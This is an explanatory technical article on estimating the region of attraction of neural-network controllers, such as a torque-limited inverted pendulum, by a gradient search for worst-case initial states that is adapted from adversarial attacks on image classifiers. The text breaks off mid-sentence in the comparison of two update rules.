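# Estimating Regions of Attraction of Neural-Network Controllers by Gradient Search for Worst-Case Initial States

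## Feedback control, stability and the region of attraction

A feedback controller measures what a machine is doing, computes a correction, applies it and measures again, many times a second. Autopilots and balancing robots work this way. Engineers can derive the rule for the correction from the machine's equations of motion, or they can train a neural network to supply it, usually by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network by trial and error towards actions that earn more reward. A trained network may balance a robot from every starting state its designers tried, but they still wouldn't know how hard someone can push the robot before the network fails to bring it back. Control theorists describe this limit using the region of attraction (ROA), the set of all initial conditions from which the controlled machine returns to its target.

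Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, estimate regions of attraction for neural-network controllers by searching for the initial condition with the worst outcome. Their search technique comes from research on how to fool image classifiers. They posted the paper on arXiv on 3 January 2022 and later published it in volume 7 of *IEEE Control Systems Letters*, with "Large-Scale" in the title changed to "High-Dimensional".

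### A pendulum and its equations

The standard small example is a pendulum balanced upside down. A motor at the pivot turns a rod with a weight at its far end, and the task is to keep the rod upright. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) uses a 0.15 kg pendulum half a metre long and a motor that delivers at most 0.7 newton metres (Nm) of torque. Havens and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that paper, used the same pendulum and network.

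Two numbers describe the pendulum at any instant: its angle $\theta$ from upright and its angular velocity $q$. Together they make up the *state*, $x = (\theta, q)$, which holds everything about the present that bears on the future. The controller supplies an action $u$, here the torque. In time steps of 0.02 seconds, the pendulum moves according to

$$\theta(t+1) = \theta(t) + 0.02\, q(t)$$

$$q(t+1) = q(t) + \frac{0.02}{ml^2}\,\Big[\mathrm{sat}(u(t)) - \mu\, q(t) + mgl\sin\theta(t)\Big]$$

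where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ the length, $m$ the mass and $\mu$ a friction coefficient. The function sat cuts any torque above 0.7 Nm, in either direction, down to 0.7. Inside the square brackets, the first term is the motor's torque, the middle term is friction and the sine term is gravity pulling the rod away from upright.

For systems in general, Havens and colleagues write

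$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), \qquad y(t) = h(x(t)).$$

Here $f$ is the law of motion and the *observation* $y$ is the sensors' output. If the sensors measure angle and velocity, $h$ returns the state unchanged, whereas a camera makes $y$ a long list of pixel values. The *policy* $K$ maps observations to actions. Yin and colleagues' policy is a network with two layers of 32 units that maps the angle and velocity to a torque.

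Substituting the policy for $u$ in the law of motion gives the *closed loop*, $x(t+1) = f(x(t), K(h(x(t))))$. Each state determines the next, so the initial state determines the whole trajectory. A *rollout* is one simulated run of the closed loop from a given initial state.

### Stability, and what a weak motor does to it

An *equilibrium* is a state that the closed loop stays in once it gets there. For the pendulum, it is the upright rod at rest, $x = 0$. Yin and colleagues ensured this by holding the network's bias terms (the constants each layer adds to its sums) at zero during training, so the network outputs no torque when both inputs are zero.

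Staying at rest when started exactly at the equilibrium is a weak property, since even a coin balanced on its edge has it. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, calls an equilibrium *asymptotically stable* if it meets two conditions. First, for every distance $\varepsilon$ there is a smaller distance such that a system starting within it always stays within $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium. Second, trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium converge to it over time. The second condition does not guarantee the first. For example, a controller that swings a pendulum up by pumping energy into it will bring the rod to the top, but a slight nudge there can send the rod round a full circle before it returns.

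Asymptotic stability promises convergence from some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, possibly a tiny one. The ROA is the full extent of that promise:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, x(0) : \lim_{t\to\infty} x(t) = 0 \,\}.$$

For the pendulum, the motor's torque limit shrinks this set. Gravity pulls the rod away from upright with a torque of $mgl\sin\theta$, which peaks at about 0.74 Nm when the rod is horizontal. A motor that could apply up to 1.47 Nm could oppose gravity with twice its torque at every angle. The rod would then behave as if gravity pointed upwards, and would settle at the top from almost anywhere. The actual motor can apply at most 0.7 Nm, which gravity's torque reaches at about 72 degrees from upright.

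Suppose the rod starts at rest at 80 degrees. Gravity exerts a torque of about 0.725 Nm away from the top, while the motor at full torque exerts only 0.7 Nm toward it, so the rod falls. It passes the horizontal and stops near 108 degrees, where gravity's torque has dropped back to 0.7 Nm and balances the motor's. No amount of training would enable the network to drive the rod straight back up from this starting position.

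A weaker motor can hold the rod still only over a smaller range of angles. *Lyapunov-Based Certified Region-of-Attraction Estimation for Constrained LQR-Controlled Systems* (Demirhan Coskun, Coskun et al., 2026) studies a heavier pendulum, whose gravity torque peaks at 2.98 Nm, and limits the motor's torque to a half, a quarter and an eighth of that peak. By trigonometry, the largest angles at which these motors can hold the rod still are about 30, 14 and 7 degrees.

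Tedrake notes that a controller can sometimes get around the torque limit by swinging the rod back and forth, adding energy with each swing, until it reaches the top. This may be impossible if there is friction and the torque limit is too severe.

Whether the rod can recover depends on its velocity as well as its angle. A rod at 50 degrees that is moving fast outward may not recover, while a rod at 80 degrees with some inward speed may. So the ROA is a region in the plane of angle and velocity, and its shape depends on the particular network as well as the motor.

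### Errors on the safe side and on the other

The exact ROA of a nonlinear system rarely has a formula, so engineers estimate it. An *inner estimate* lies wholly inside the true ROA but may miss part of it, while an *over-estimate* contains initial states outside it.

Suppose a network can recover the rod from rest at any angle up to 60 degrees. An engineer who estimates the limit at 50 degrees only gives up ten degrees of usable range, but one who estimates it at 65 will sooner or later release the rod at 62, and it will fall. This is a nuisance on a laboratory bench. For systems whose motors cannot produce every motion on demand, Gross, Maywald and colleagues warn in *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller* that a failure of control may end in an unsafe state from which the system cannot recover. An estimate used to decide where a machine may operate must therefore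 lie inside the true region of attraction, and making it large is a secondary goal.

Rollouts alone cannot determine which kind of estimate one has. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fici, Wahby and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the ROA of a two-wheeled balancing robot, points out that purely data-driven methods cannot ensure that the states they label stable converge. The problem is worst near the edge of the ROA, where a small error is enough to turn recovery into failure, as *Adaptive Data Harvesting for Efficient Neural Network Learning with Universal Constraints* (2026) notes for the torque-limited pendulum.

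Dense sampling is feasible with two state variables. Demirhan Coskun and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations for each version of their pendulum to approximate its true region of attraction. But the number of simulations needed to cover a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, a grid needs 10,000 simulations for the pendulum and a trillion for a cart that balances two linked poles, which has six state variables.

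A proof usually relies on a *Lyapunov function*, a function $V$ of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every trajectory in some region. $V$ can be pictured as height in a bowl with the equilibrium at the bottom. If $V$ decreases everywhere in the set of states whose height is at most some level $\rho$, except at the equilibrium itself, then a trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it and keeps descending towards the bottom. The whole set is then an inner estimate of the ROA, including the states that were never simulated. Such estimates tend to be conservative. For the pendulum, Yin and colleagues' proof yields an ellipse that has to stay within 0.73 radians (about 42 degrees) of upright, because their bounds on the sine function hold only there, whereas the motor can hold the rod still up to 72 degrees from upright.

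### Three obstacles to a proof

Havens and colleagues set out to analyse controllers for which proofs of this kind run into trouble, and they name three reasons.

One is the size of the network. Yin and colleagues' pendulum network has 1,120 weights, counted layer by layer, and Havens and colleagues report that the proof technique does not scale well beyond about a thousand parameters. Networks trained by deep reinforcement learning can be far larger, and any network that takes images as input needs many more weights.

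The camera adds a separate difficulty. A proof about all states in a region needs a mathematical description of $h$, and nobody has a usable formula for how the angle of a rod determines the colours of thousands of pixels. Engineers do have rendering software that produces the image for a given state. This is enough to run a rollout, but it offers little help in bounding the controller's behaviour over a whole region at once. Havens and colleagues assume only that the scene is static, so that the same state always gives the same image.

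Finally, the controller may need memory. A single image of a pendulum shows its angle but not its velocity, so the policy needs at least two frames. Two colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels contain 42,336 numbers. Havens and colleagues let the action depend on a window of $N$ time steps. The policy takes in the current observation, along with the observation and action from each of the previous $N-1$ steps.

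The current angle and velocity alone no longer determine the next angle and velocity. Methods that train a second network to serve as a Lyapunov function typically assume that they do, so these methods may not apply to such controllers. The ROA is still well defined, because the initial state determines the entire trajectory given a fixed rule for filling the window at the start.

One can still start the closed loop in a chosen state and observe where it ends up. Havens and colleagues build their method on such tests and take the rest of it from work on adversarial attacks against image classifiers.

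### How to fool an image classifier

An *adversarial example* is an input that looks almost the same as an ordinary one but that a classifier gets wrong. A change to a photograph may be too small for any human to notice, yet make the network give a wrong answer with high confidence. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat the search for such inputs as a maximisation problem.

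The attacker starts with a trained network, an image and the image's correct label. A *loss* $L$ measures how badly the network's output fits the label; it is low when the network is confidently right. The attacker searches a small ball around the original image for the image with the highest loss. In the common version of the attack, the ball contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$.

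To find it, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, how fast the loss would rise with a slight increase in each pixel's value. Training a network uses the same calculus to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay as they are and the image changes. An earlier attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$: it raises every pixel whose gradient is positive and lowers every pixel whose gradient is negative. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects each one. If $z^k$ is the image after $k$ steps,

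$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(z^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(z^k))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the *projection*, which returns any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside. For a limit on each pixel, projection amounts to clipping. If a pixel starts at 0.50 with $\varepsilon = 0.03$, and a step takes it to 0.54, the projection sets it back to 0.53. The word "descent" is misleading, since the attack climbs the loss. It survives because climbing $L$ is the same as descending $-L$.

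Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one. To examine this risk, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball for several test images, some of handwritten digits and some small photographs. The maxima it reached were far apart, but their loss values were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not find significantly higher maxima than PGD does, though they granted that isolated higher ones may exist. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) still call PGD a de facto method for testing vision models, though the current recommendation is to run thousands of steps for a single image.

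### From pixels to initial states

Havens and colleagues keep the gradient ascent and the projection, but search over the initial state of the closed loop instead of the pixels of an image. They replace the loss with the squared distance from the equilibrium after a fixed number $T$ of time steps, a computable proxy for convergence in the limit.

| | Attack on a classifier | Search for an ROA |
|---|---|---|
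| What varies | the pixels of an image | the initial state |
| What stays fixed | the network's weights | the system and the policy |
| Allowed set | a small ball around the given image | a ball or ellipsoid around the equilibrium |
| Quantity to raise | the loss | squared distance from the equilibrium at step $T$ |
| A successful find | an image that the network misclassifies | a start from which the loop is still too far away at step $T$ |

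Even when the controller takes camera images as input, the search varies only the starting state, not the images. The camera or its simulated replacement produces the images that follow from that state. For the pendulum, the search is therefore over two numbers, the starting angle and velocity, instead of 42,336.

The ball also has a different role in ROA estimation. An attacker fixes its size in advance, small enough that the altered image still looks like the original, whereas Havens and colleagues look for the largest set around the equilibrium in which the search finds no failure. They state that the result is not a rigorous inner estimate. Mądry and colleagues observed the clustering of peaks in image classifiers, and it may not hold for a pendulum's distance from upright after $T$ steps, which is a different function.

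## Stating the problem as a search for the worst initial state

Havens and colleagues write $g_t(\xi)$ for the state that the closed loop reaches $t$ steps after starting at $\xi$. A rollout of $t$ steps gives this state, so a formula for $g_t$ is unnecessary.

The sets they test have the form

$$\hat{\mathcal R}(p,r,C)=\{\xi : \|C\xi\|_p\le r\}.$$

The and $r$ parameter controls the set's size, the matrix $C$ stretches and tilts it, and $p$ determines which of three ways of measuring length is used. With $p=2$ (ordinary distance) and $C=I$ (the identity matrix), the set is a ball of radius $r$ around the equilibrium. Any other invertible $C$ turns the ball into an ellipsoid. The engineer fixes $C$ and $p$, then looks for the largest $r$ that keeps the set inside the ROA.

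### From convergence to a maximum

A single initial state that fails to converge rules a set out, so it is enough to know how the worst member behaves:

$$\max_{\xi\in\hat{\mathcal R}(p,r,C)}\Big(\limsup_{t\to\infty}\|g_t(\xi)\|^2\Big)=0.$$

The limit superior (limsup) is the highest level that the squared distance keeps approaching, however long one waits. An ordinary limit may not exist. For example, a rod that swings back and forth forever has no limiting distance from upright, but its squared distance has a limit superior above zero. Squared distances are never negative, so if the limit superior is zero, the squared distance converges to zero. The condition therefore holds exactly when the set lies in the ROA.

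For a computable version, Havens and colleagues pick a horizon $T$ and a small threshold $\delta$, define $L_T(\xi)=\|g_T(\xi)\|^2$, and check whether

$$\max_{\xi\in\hat{\mathcal R}(p,r,C)} L_T(\xi)\le\delta.$$

With $\delta=0.01$, a rollout passes if it ends within 0.1 of the equilibrium, since $L_T$ is a squared distance. The next section explains how to search for the maximum using gradient steps.

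The test puts no condition on the steps before $T$, so a rollout may go well outside the candidate set and still pass if it returns by step $T$. Packard, Topcu and colleagues (2009) point out in *Quantitative Local Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* that simple shapes inside an ROA are likewise not invariant, meaning that trajectories can leave them. An engineer who also needs the rod to stay within some angle on its way back has to check that separately.

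### The finite-horizon ROA

The initial states that pass at step $T$ form the *finite-horizon ROA*,

$$\tilde{\mathcal R}(T,\delta)=\{x(0) : \|g_T(x(0))\|^2\le\delta\}.$$

Havens and colleagues prove a lemma that connects this set to the true ROA. Hold $\delta$ fixed and collect the initial states whose rollouts are within the threshold at step $T$ and at every step after it. Raising $T$ removes conditions, so this collection can only grow. Taken together over all $T$, it contains every initial state whose rollout eventually comes within the threshold and stays there for good. Lowering $\delta$ can only shrink that larger collection, and the initial states that survive every $\delta$ are the ROA:

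$$\mathcal R=\lim_{\delta\to0}\Big(\liminf_{T\to\infty}\tilde{\mathcal R}(T,\delta)\Big)=\bigcap_{\delta>0}\ \bigcup_{T\ge0}\ \bigcap_{t\ge T}\tilde{\mathcal R}(t,\delta).$$

Read from left to right, the three set operations on the right-hand side mean "for every $\delta$ there is a $T$ such that for all $t\ge T$", which is the standard definition of convergence to zero. Because the lemma only restates this definition in terms of sets, it holds for any closed loop but does not determine how large $T$ must be for a particular one.

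The limit $T \to \infty$ has to come before $\delta \to 0$. If $\delta$ goes to zero first with $T$ fixed, only initial states that land exactly on the equilibrium at step $T$ remain. In many systems the only such state is the equilibrium itself, because trajectories from other states approach it without ever reaching it. Sending $T$ to infinity afterwards does not recover the excluded states. In practice, a stricter threshold $\delta$ therefore needs a longer horizon $T$.

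A single pair of $T$ and $\delta$ guarantees neither an inner estimate nor an outer one. Take a system with two variables that do not interact:

$$x_1(t+1)=0.99\,x_1(t),\qquad x_2(t+1)=1.01\,x_2(t).$$

The first variable decays by 1% per step and the second grows by 1%, so the true ROA is the line $x_2=0$. With $T=100$ and $\delta=0.01$, the finite-horizon ROA is an ellipse that reaches 0.27 along the first axis and 0.037 along the second. The initial state $(0.5,\,0)$ converges but fails the test because it needs 161 steps to come within 0.1 of the equilibrium. The initial state $(0,\,0.01)$ passes because it is only 0.027 from the equilibrium at step 100, but it keeps moving away and crosses the 0.1 threshold at step 232.

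This example is extreme because the equilibrium is unstable, but a stable equilibrium causes the same problem if its ROA is smaller than the threshold. A controller that lets the rod settle three degrees off upright also passes with $\delta=0.01$, although its rollouts never converge to zero. Havens and colleagues defend the finite-horizon notion because real machines run for finite times. Few users would mind the three-degree offset, but they would mind a slow drift that ends in a fall.

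A rollout that fails because it converges slowly only makes the estimate smaller, which is a safe error. To rule out the dangerous error, one can choose $\delta$ so that every state within the threshold is already known to lie in the ROA. Any rollout that passes at step $T$ will then converge, so the finite-horizon ROA is an inner estimate. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Free-Floating Systems under Time-Varying LQR Control* (2024) imposes a similar condition, requiring the goal region at the end of a planned motion to lie inside the ROA of the controller that takes over there. Havens and colleagues choose $T$ and $\delta$ by judgement, without this check. For a controller with memory, the check would also have to cover the stored observations and actions.

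Cunis (2023), in *Probabilistic Region-of-Attraction Estimation with Scenario Optimization and Converse Theorems*, builds the safeguard into the test itself. He starts from the same difficulty, that no finite rollout can settle beyond doubt whether a trajectory converges. (In general no algorithm can decide membership of the ROA, a limit that a later section takes up.) His test adds up the squared distances along the whole rollout and accepts an initial state if

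$$\sum_{k=0}^{T}\|x(k)\|^2<(T+1)\,\tilde r^{\,2},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the radius of a small ball from which trajectories are known to converge. If $T+1$ squared distances sum to less than $(T+1)\,\tilde r^{\,2}$, at least one of them is below $\tilde r^{\,2}$. The rollout has therefore entered the small ball at some step, and convergence follows. Every accepted state lies in the ROA, and every state in the ROA passes for some $T$. The price is that someone has to establish $\tilde r$ first.

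*Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* (2022) does not use a threshold near the equilibrium. Its algorithm samples initial states from a candidate set and checks whether each trajectory returns to that set within $k$ steps. Under further conditions, a set with this property is an inner approximation of the ROA, even if trajectories leave it temporarily.

Any ball or ellipsoid wholly inside the ROA will pass the simpler test of Havens and colleagues once $T$ is large enough, provided that the equilibrium is asymptotically stable and the closed loop is continuous. This is because each initial state in the set has some step after which its rollout stays within the threshold, nearby initial states share that step, and finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the set. The required $T$ usually grows without limit as the set approaches the edge of the ROA, so a test with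 a fixed horizon tends to exclude a thin layer near that edge.

### Bisection on the radius

With $C$, $p$, $T$ and $\delta$ fixed, $r$ is the only free parameter. Let $\varphi(r)$ be the maximum of $L_T$ over the candidate set of size $r$. Each set contains all the smaller ones (any initial state with $\|C\xi\|_p\le1$ also satisfies $\|C\xi\|_p\le2$), so $\varphi$ cannot fall as $r$ grows, however irregular $L_T$ is. The verdict therefore changes from pass to fail at most once, at the distance (measured by $\|C\xi\|_p$) from the equilibrium to the nearest initial state that fails.

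Bisection finds this point. The engineer keeps one radius that passes and a larger one that fails, tests the radius midway between them, and uses it to replace whichever one had the same result. Each test halves the gap, so ten tests shrink it by a factor of 1,024.

All of this assumes an exact maximum, but a gradient search returns only the worst initial state it finds, which gives a lower bound on $\varphi(r)$. A "fail" is still conclusive for the given $T$ and $\delta$, because one rollout from the failing state confirms it and every larger set also contains that state. A "pass" means only that the search found no failing state. Packard and colleagues label the two outcomes of such simulations "no" and "maybe yes".

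Bisection handles a missed failure badly because it never goes back below a radius that has passed. Suppose the nearest failing state is at distance 0.6 and the bisection starts between 0 and 2. If the search at $r=1$ misses the failure, the procedure then looks only between 1 and 2, so its answer will be at least two-thirds too large, whatever the later searches find. A search at $r=1.5$ may even return a failing state at distance 0.7, inside the set that has just passed. Plain bisection would record only that $r=1.5$ failed and discard the state's location. Keeping the location takes no extra computation, and the procedure can then lower the failing end to 0.7 and search again below that.

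Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas (2010), in *Nonlinear Region of Attraction Analysis for Flight Control Verification and Validation*, use failures this way, but with random sampling instead of gradients. They draw initial states on the surface of an ellipsoid that is certainly too large. Whenever one diverges, they record the ellipsoid's size as an upper bound, multiply its squared radius by 0.995 and continue until they reach their simulation limit. For a four-variable model of a small-scale NASA transport aircraft, the simulations gave only an upper bound, $r=1.94$, while a Lyapunov proof showed that the ellipsoid with $r=1.83$ was safe. The largest safe ellipsoid of that shape therefore lies between these two sizes, which differ by about 6%.

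### Choosing the shape

The choice of $C$ is partly a matter of units. A pendulum's state combines an angle in radians with a velocity in radians per second, and the plain ball treats half a radian as equivalent to half a radian per second for no physical reason. Chakraborty and colleagues divide each variable by the largest deviation they expect in operation. They try two such scalings on a two-variable version of the aircraft model, to which they added an artificial nonlinearity for illustration:

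| Scaling (angle of attack, pitch rate) | Largest $r$ proved | Half-widths of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 20°, 50°/s | 1.33 | 26.5°, 66°/s |
| 10°, 50°/s | 2.39 | 23.9°, 119°/s |

Both ellipses nearly touch an unstable trajectory, so neither can grow much. But the narrower scaling loses less than three degrees of angle and gains 53 degrees per second of pitch rate, which makes its ellipse about 60% larger in area. The radii cannot be compared because each is in the units of its own $C$.

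A diagonal $C$ only stretches the set along the axes. To fit the pendulum's ROA, the set must also tilt, because a leaning rod is easier to save when it is moving back towards upright than when it is moving outward. Off-diagonal entries in $C$ tilt the set, but someone has to choose them. An ellipsoid in $n$ dimensions has $n(n+1)/2$ free parameters, which is 3 for the pendulum, 21 for a cart with two linked poles and 500,500 for a system with a thousand variables. Havens and colleagues concede that they must fix $C$ beforehand and that no general method of optimising it scales to arbitrary dimensions. They suggest that even trying random matrices may improve considerably on the ball.

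The exponent $p$ can be 1, 2 or $\infty$. With $p=\infty$ and a diagonal $C$, the set is a box, which an operator can read as a separate limit on each variable. With $p=1$ it is a diamond, whose corners extend far along a few directions while its faces stay close to the center. For equal $r$ and $C$, the diamond fits inside the ellipsoid ($p=2$) and the ellipsoid fits inside the box. But the largest $r$ that passes differs for each, so which set covers the most depends on the shape of the ROA. On the pendulum, Havens and colleagues got their largest improvement over the ball and the ellipsoid from a rescaled diamond.

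All these sets are convex, meaning the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. Convexity makes the projection step of PGD easy, but an ROA need not be convex or, as Cunis notes, even connected. If the ROA is curved like a banana, a convex set inside it must leave out at least one of the ends. The sets are also symmetric about the equilibrium, so a failure at $\xi$ excludes both $\xi$ and $-\xi$, even if the controller handles $-\xi$ easily. Chakraborty and colleagues had this problem with their aircraft, whose range of interest extends further towards positive angles of attack than negative ones.

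One remedy is to combine several sets. *Region of Attraction Estimation Using Union Theorem in Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) begins with an ellipsoid centred on the equilibrium and adds others with shifted centres. In a three-variable example, the centres are shifted in 14 directions, one for each corner and face of a box. The same idea would work for a gradient search, because replacing $\xi$ by $\xi-c$ in the definition of the set moves its centre to $c$ and leaves $L_T$ unchanged. Each extra set would need its own search, and each search could miss a failure.

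### A system with a known answer

For one family of systems the true ROA and $L_T$ both have exact formulas, which makes it possible to separate the error due to $T$ and $\delta$ from the error due to the search. Packard and colleagues trace the family to work by Davison and Kurak in 1971. It runs in continuous time:

$$x'=-(1-x^\top Mx)\,x,$$

where $M$ is any symmetric positive definite matrix, so that $x^\top Mx$ is positive except at $x=0$. Let $V=x^\top Mx$. Differentiating gives $V'=2V(V-1)$, which is negative for $0<V<1$. Any trajectory that starts with $V<1$ therefore sinks to the equilibrium. At $V=1$ the state stands still, and beyond it the state moves outward. The ROA is the ellipsoid $x^\top Mx<1$.

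The right-hand side of the equation is always a multiple of $x$, so each trajectory moves along a straight line through the equilibrium. Write $x(t)=s(t)\,x_0$ with $s(0)=1$, and let $q=x_0^\top Mx_0$. Then

$$s'=-(1-qs^2)\,s.$$

Substituting $v=1/s^2$ turns this into a linear equation, $v'=2v-2q$, with the solution $v=q+(1-q)e^{2t}$. Since the squared distance is $|x_0|^2/v$,

$$L_T(x_0)=\frac{|x_0|^2\,e^{-2t}}{1-q+q\,e^{-2t}},$$

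where $t$ is the time that $T$ steps take. At $t=0$ the formula gives $|x_0|^2$, as it should, and with $q=1$ it gives $|x_0|^2$ at all times. For $q>1$ the denominator reaches zero at $t=\tfrac12\ln\frac{q}{q-1}$, when the state runs off to infinity. A trajectory that starts 5% outside the boundary gets there in about 1.2 time units. After that moment the formula yields meaningless negative numbers, which are of course below $\delta$, so a program has to count such initial states as failures explicitly.

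Now set $\eta=e^{-2t}$ and solve $L_T\le\delta$ for $x_0$. The finite-horizon ROA turns out to be an ellipsoid as well:

$$x_0^\top\Big[(1-\eta)M+\frac{\eta}{\delta}I\Big]x_0\le1.$$

The order of the limits matters because the bracket contains the term $\eta/\delta$. If $t$ grows while $\delta$ is fixed, $\eta$ tends to zero and the matrix tends to $M$, but if $\delta$ shrinks to zero while $t$ is fixed, $\eta/\delta$ grows without bound and the ellipsoid collapses onto the equilibrium.

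Havens and colleagues use steps of 0.1 time units, $T=100$ and $\delta=0.01$ when they test their method on this system in up to a thousand dimensions. That makes $t=10$ and $\eta=e^{-20}$, or about $2.06\times10^{-9}$. For $M=I$, where the true ROA is the ball of radius 1, the formula gives these radii:

| Steps $T$ | Time $t$ | Radius of the finite-horizon ROA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.264 |
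| 20 | 2 | 0.596 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9999999 |

At $T=100$ the shortfall is about one part in ten million. It grows with the square of the ROA's extent but stays below one part in a million if the ROA reaches no further than three units from the equilibrium. Along an axis where the ROA reaches less than 0.1, the ROA lies within the threshold, and the finite-horizon ROA is too long instead of too short, by at most about one part in a billion. With these settings, a noticeable over-estimate on this system must come from a search that missed a failing state or from numerical error, not from $T$ and $\delta$.

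The loss from a poor choice of shape is far larger. Packard and colleagues give the size of the largest ellipsoid of a prescribed shape that fits inside this ROA. In the notation used here, for $p=2$,

$$r^*=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}\big((C^\top C)^{-1}M\big)}},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. If $C^\top C=M$, then $r^*=1$ and the candidate set fills the ROA. With $C=I$ the set is a ball, and the ROA's shortest half-axis limits its radius. In ten dimensions, if nine half-axes have length 1 and one has length ½, the best ball has radius ½ and contains 1/512 of the ROA's volume.

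## Two gradient updates for finding the worst initial state

The program starts its search from a randomly chosen state. An attack on an image classifier can start from the original image, but this search can't start from the equilibrium, which is the counterpart of that image. $L_T$ has its minimum value, zero, at the equilibrium, so its gradient vanishes there and gives no direction to move in. The full procedure of Havens and colleagues is as follows.

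1. Fix $C$, $p$, $T$ and $\delta$, and choose a radius $r$ by bisection.
2. Draw a random initial state $\xi^0$ on the boundary of the candidate set.
3. Run the closed loop for $T$ steps from the current state, record $L_T$, compute the gradient $\nabla L_T$ and use it to move to a new state. Repeat until $L_T$ stops rising or a limit on the number of iterations is reached.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from several more random states, and keep the largest $L_T$ seen in any of the runs.
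5. Compare this value with $\delta$. If it is larger, $r$ fails; otherwise $r$ passes.
6. Use the verdict to choose the next $r$, and repeat from step 2 until the bisection is precise enough. The answer is the largest radius that passed.

Step 4 can stop as soon as the search finds a state with $L_T>\delta$. For a radius that passes, the search must run every iteration from every start. With ten radii, 20 random starts per radius and 15 iterations per start, the procedure needs up to 3,000 gradients.

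Havens and colleagues give two rules for the move in step 3.

### A gradient step, then a projection

The PGD update carries over from image attacks almost unchanged:

$$\xi^{k+1}=\Pi\big(\xi^k+\alpha\nabla L_T(\xi^k)\big).$$

Image attacks typically keep only the sign of each component of the gradient, whereas Havens and colleagues use the gradient itself.

The rule follows from a simple approximation. Near $\xi^k$, the function $L_T$ is roughly linear, with slope $\nabla L_T(\xi^k)$. The approximation gets worse further away, so one subtracts a penalty for distance and maximises

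$$\nabla L_T(\xi^k)^\top(\xi-\xi^k)-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\xi-\xi^k\|^2$$

over the candidate set. Completing the square turns this expression into

$$-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\big\|\xi-\big(\xi^k+\alpha\nabla L_T(\xi^k)\big)\big\|^2+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\nabla L_T(\xi^k)\|^2.$$

The last term does not depend on $\xi$, so the best $\xi$ is the member of the set nearest to $\xi^k+\alpha\nabla L_T(\xi^k)$. The projection returns this point. A larger $\alpha$ weakens the penalty and lengthens the step.

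For a ball, projection scales an outside point back to length $r$. For an ellipsoid, the nearest point to an outside point $z$ is $(I+\lambda C^\top C)^{-1}z$, where the positive number $\lambda$ puts this point on the boundary. Finding $\lambda$ requires a search over one variable, which takes little computation compared with a rollout.

### Straight to the boundary

The closed-form update drops the penalty and considers only states on the boundary:

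$$\xi^{k+1}=\arg\max_{\|C\xi\|_p=r}\ \nabla L_T(\xi^k)^\top\xi.$$

Without the penalty, the new state can be far from the old one, and it always lies on the boundary because that is where a linear function reaches its maximum over such a set. Havens and colleagues justify this restriction with the intuition that the worst initial states lie on the boundary when $r$ is as large as it can be. If $L_T$ has an isolated peak deep inside the set, the PGD update can reach it but this update cannot.

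For $p=2$ the maximisation has an explicit solution. Let $\zeta=C\xi$ and $v=C^{-\top}\nabla L_T(\xi^k)$, where $C^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $C$. The objective becomes $v^\top\zeta$ and the constraint becomes $\|\zeta\|=r$. Among vectors of length $r$, the one that points along $v$ has the largest product with it, so $\zeta=rv/\|v\|$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives

$$\xi^{k+1}=\frac{r\,(C^\top C)^{-1}\nabla L_T(\xi^k)}{\|C^{-\top}\nabla L_T(\xi^k)\|}.$$

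The same substitution works for the other two norms. For $p=1$, all of $\zeta$ goes into the component where $v$ has its largest absolute value: that component becomes $r$ or $-r$, with the sign of $v$ there, and the rest become zero. For $p=\infty$, every component of $\zeta$ has size $r$ and takes the sign of the matching component of $v$. With $C=I$ and a gradient of $(3,-1)$, the three rules give:

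| $p$ | Candidate set | New state | States the rule can return in $n$ dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ball | $(0.95r,\,-0.32r)$ | any on the boundary |
| 1 | diamond | $(r,\,0)$ | $2n$ corners |
| $\infty$ | box | $(r,\,-r)$ | $2^n$ corners |

For the diamond and the box, the search therefore visits only corners after its random start. That is enough if $L_T$ is convex, because a convex function on such a set has a maximum at a corner. But $L_T$ need not be convex for a neural network with a torque limit, and the middle of an edge may lie outside the ROA while both its ends lie inside. The diamond also has few enough corners to test directly. It has four for a pendulum and 2,000 for a system with a thousand variables, so one rollout from each corner would replace the gradient search.

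### Why the horizon slows one update and not the other

The closed-form update has no step size and uses only the gradient's direction, because doubling the gradient doubles both the numerator and the denominator. In the PGD update, the gradient's length also matters. This length depends heavily on $T$ because longer rollouts from inside the ROA end closer to the equilibrium, so the final states of neighbouring starts differ less.

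Havens and colleagues compared the two updates on the pendulum with its small network. They chose an ellipsoid that barely reaches the failing region, started both updates from the same guess, and measured the distance from the current state to the nearest failing one. The closed-form update converged at roughly the same rate for every $T$ they tried. The PGD update was slower, and the number of iterations it needed grew quickly with $T$. They used the closed-form update in their main experiments.

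The comparison covers one starting guess on one small system, so it can't say much about how often either update finds the true maximum. The difference in speed has a simple explanation, though, which suggests that it is general. For a ball, when the PGD step ends outside the set, the update is

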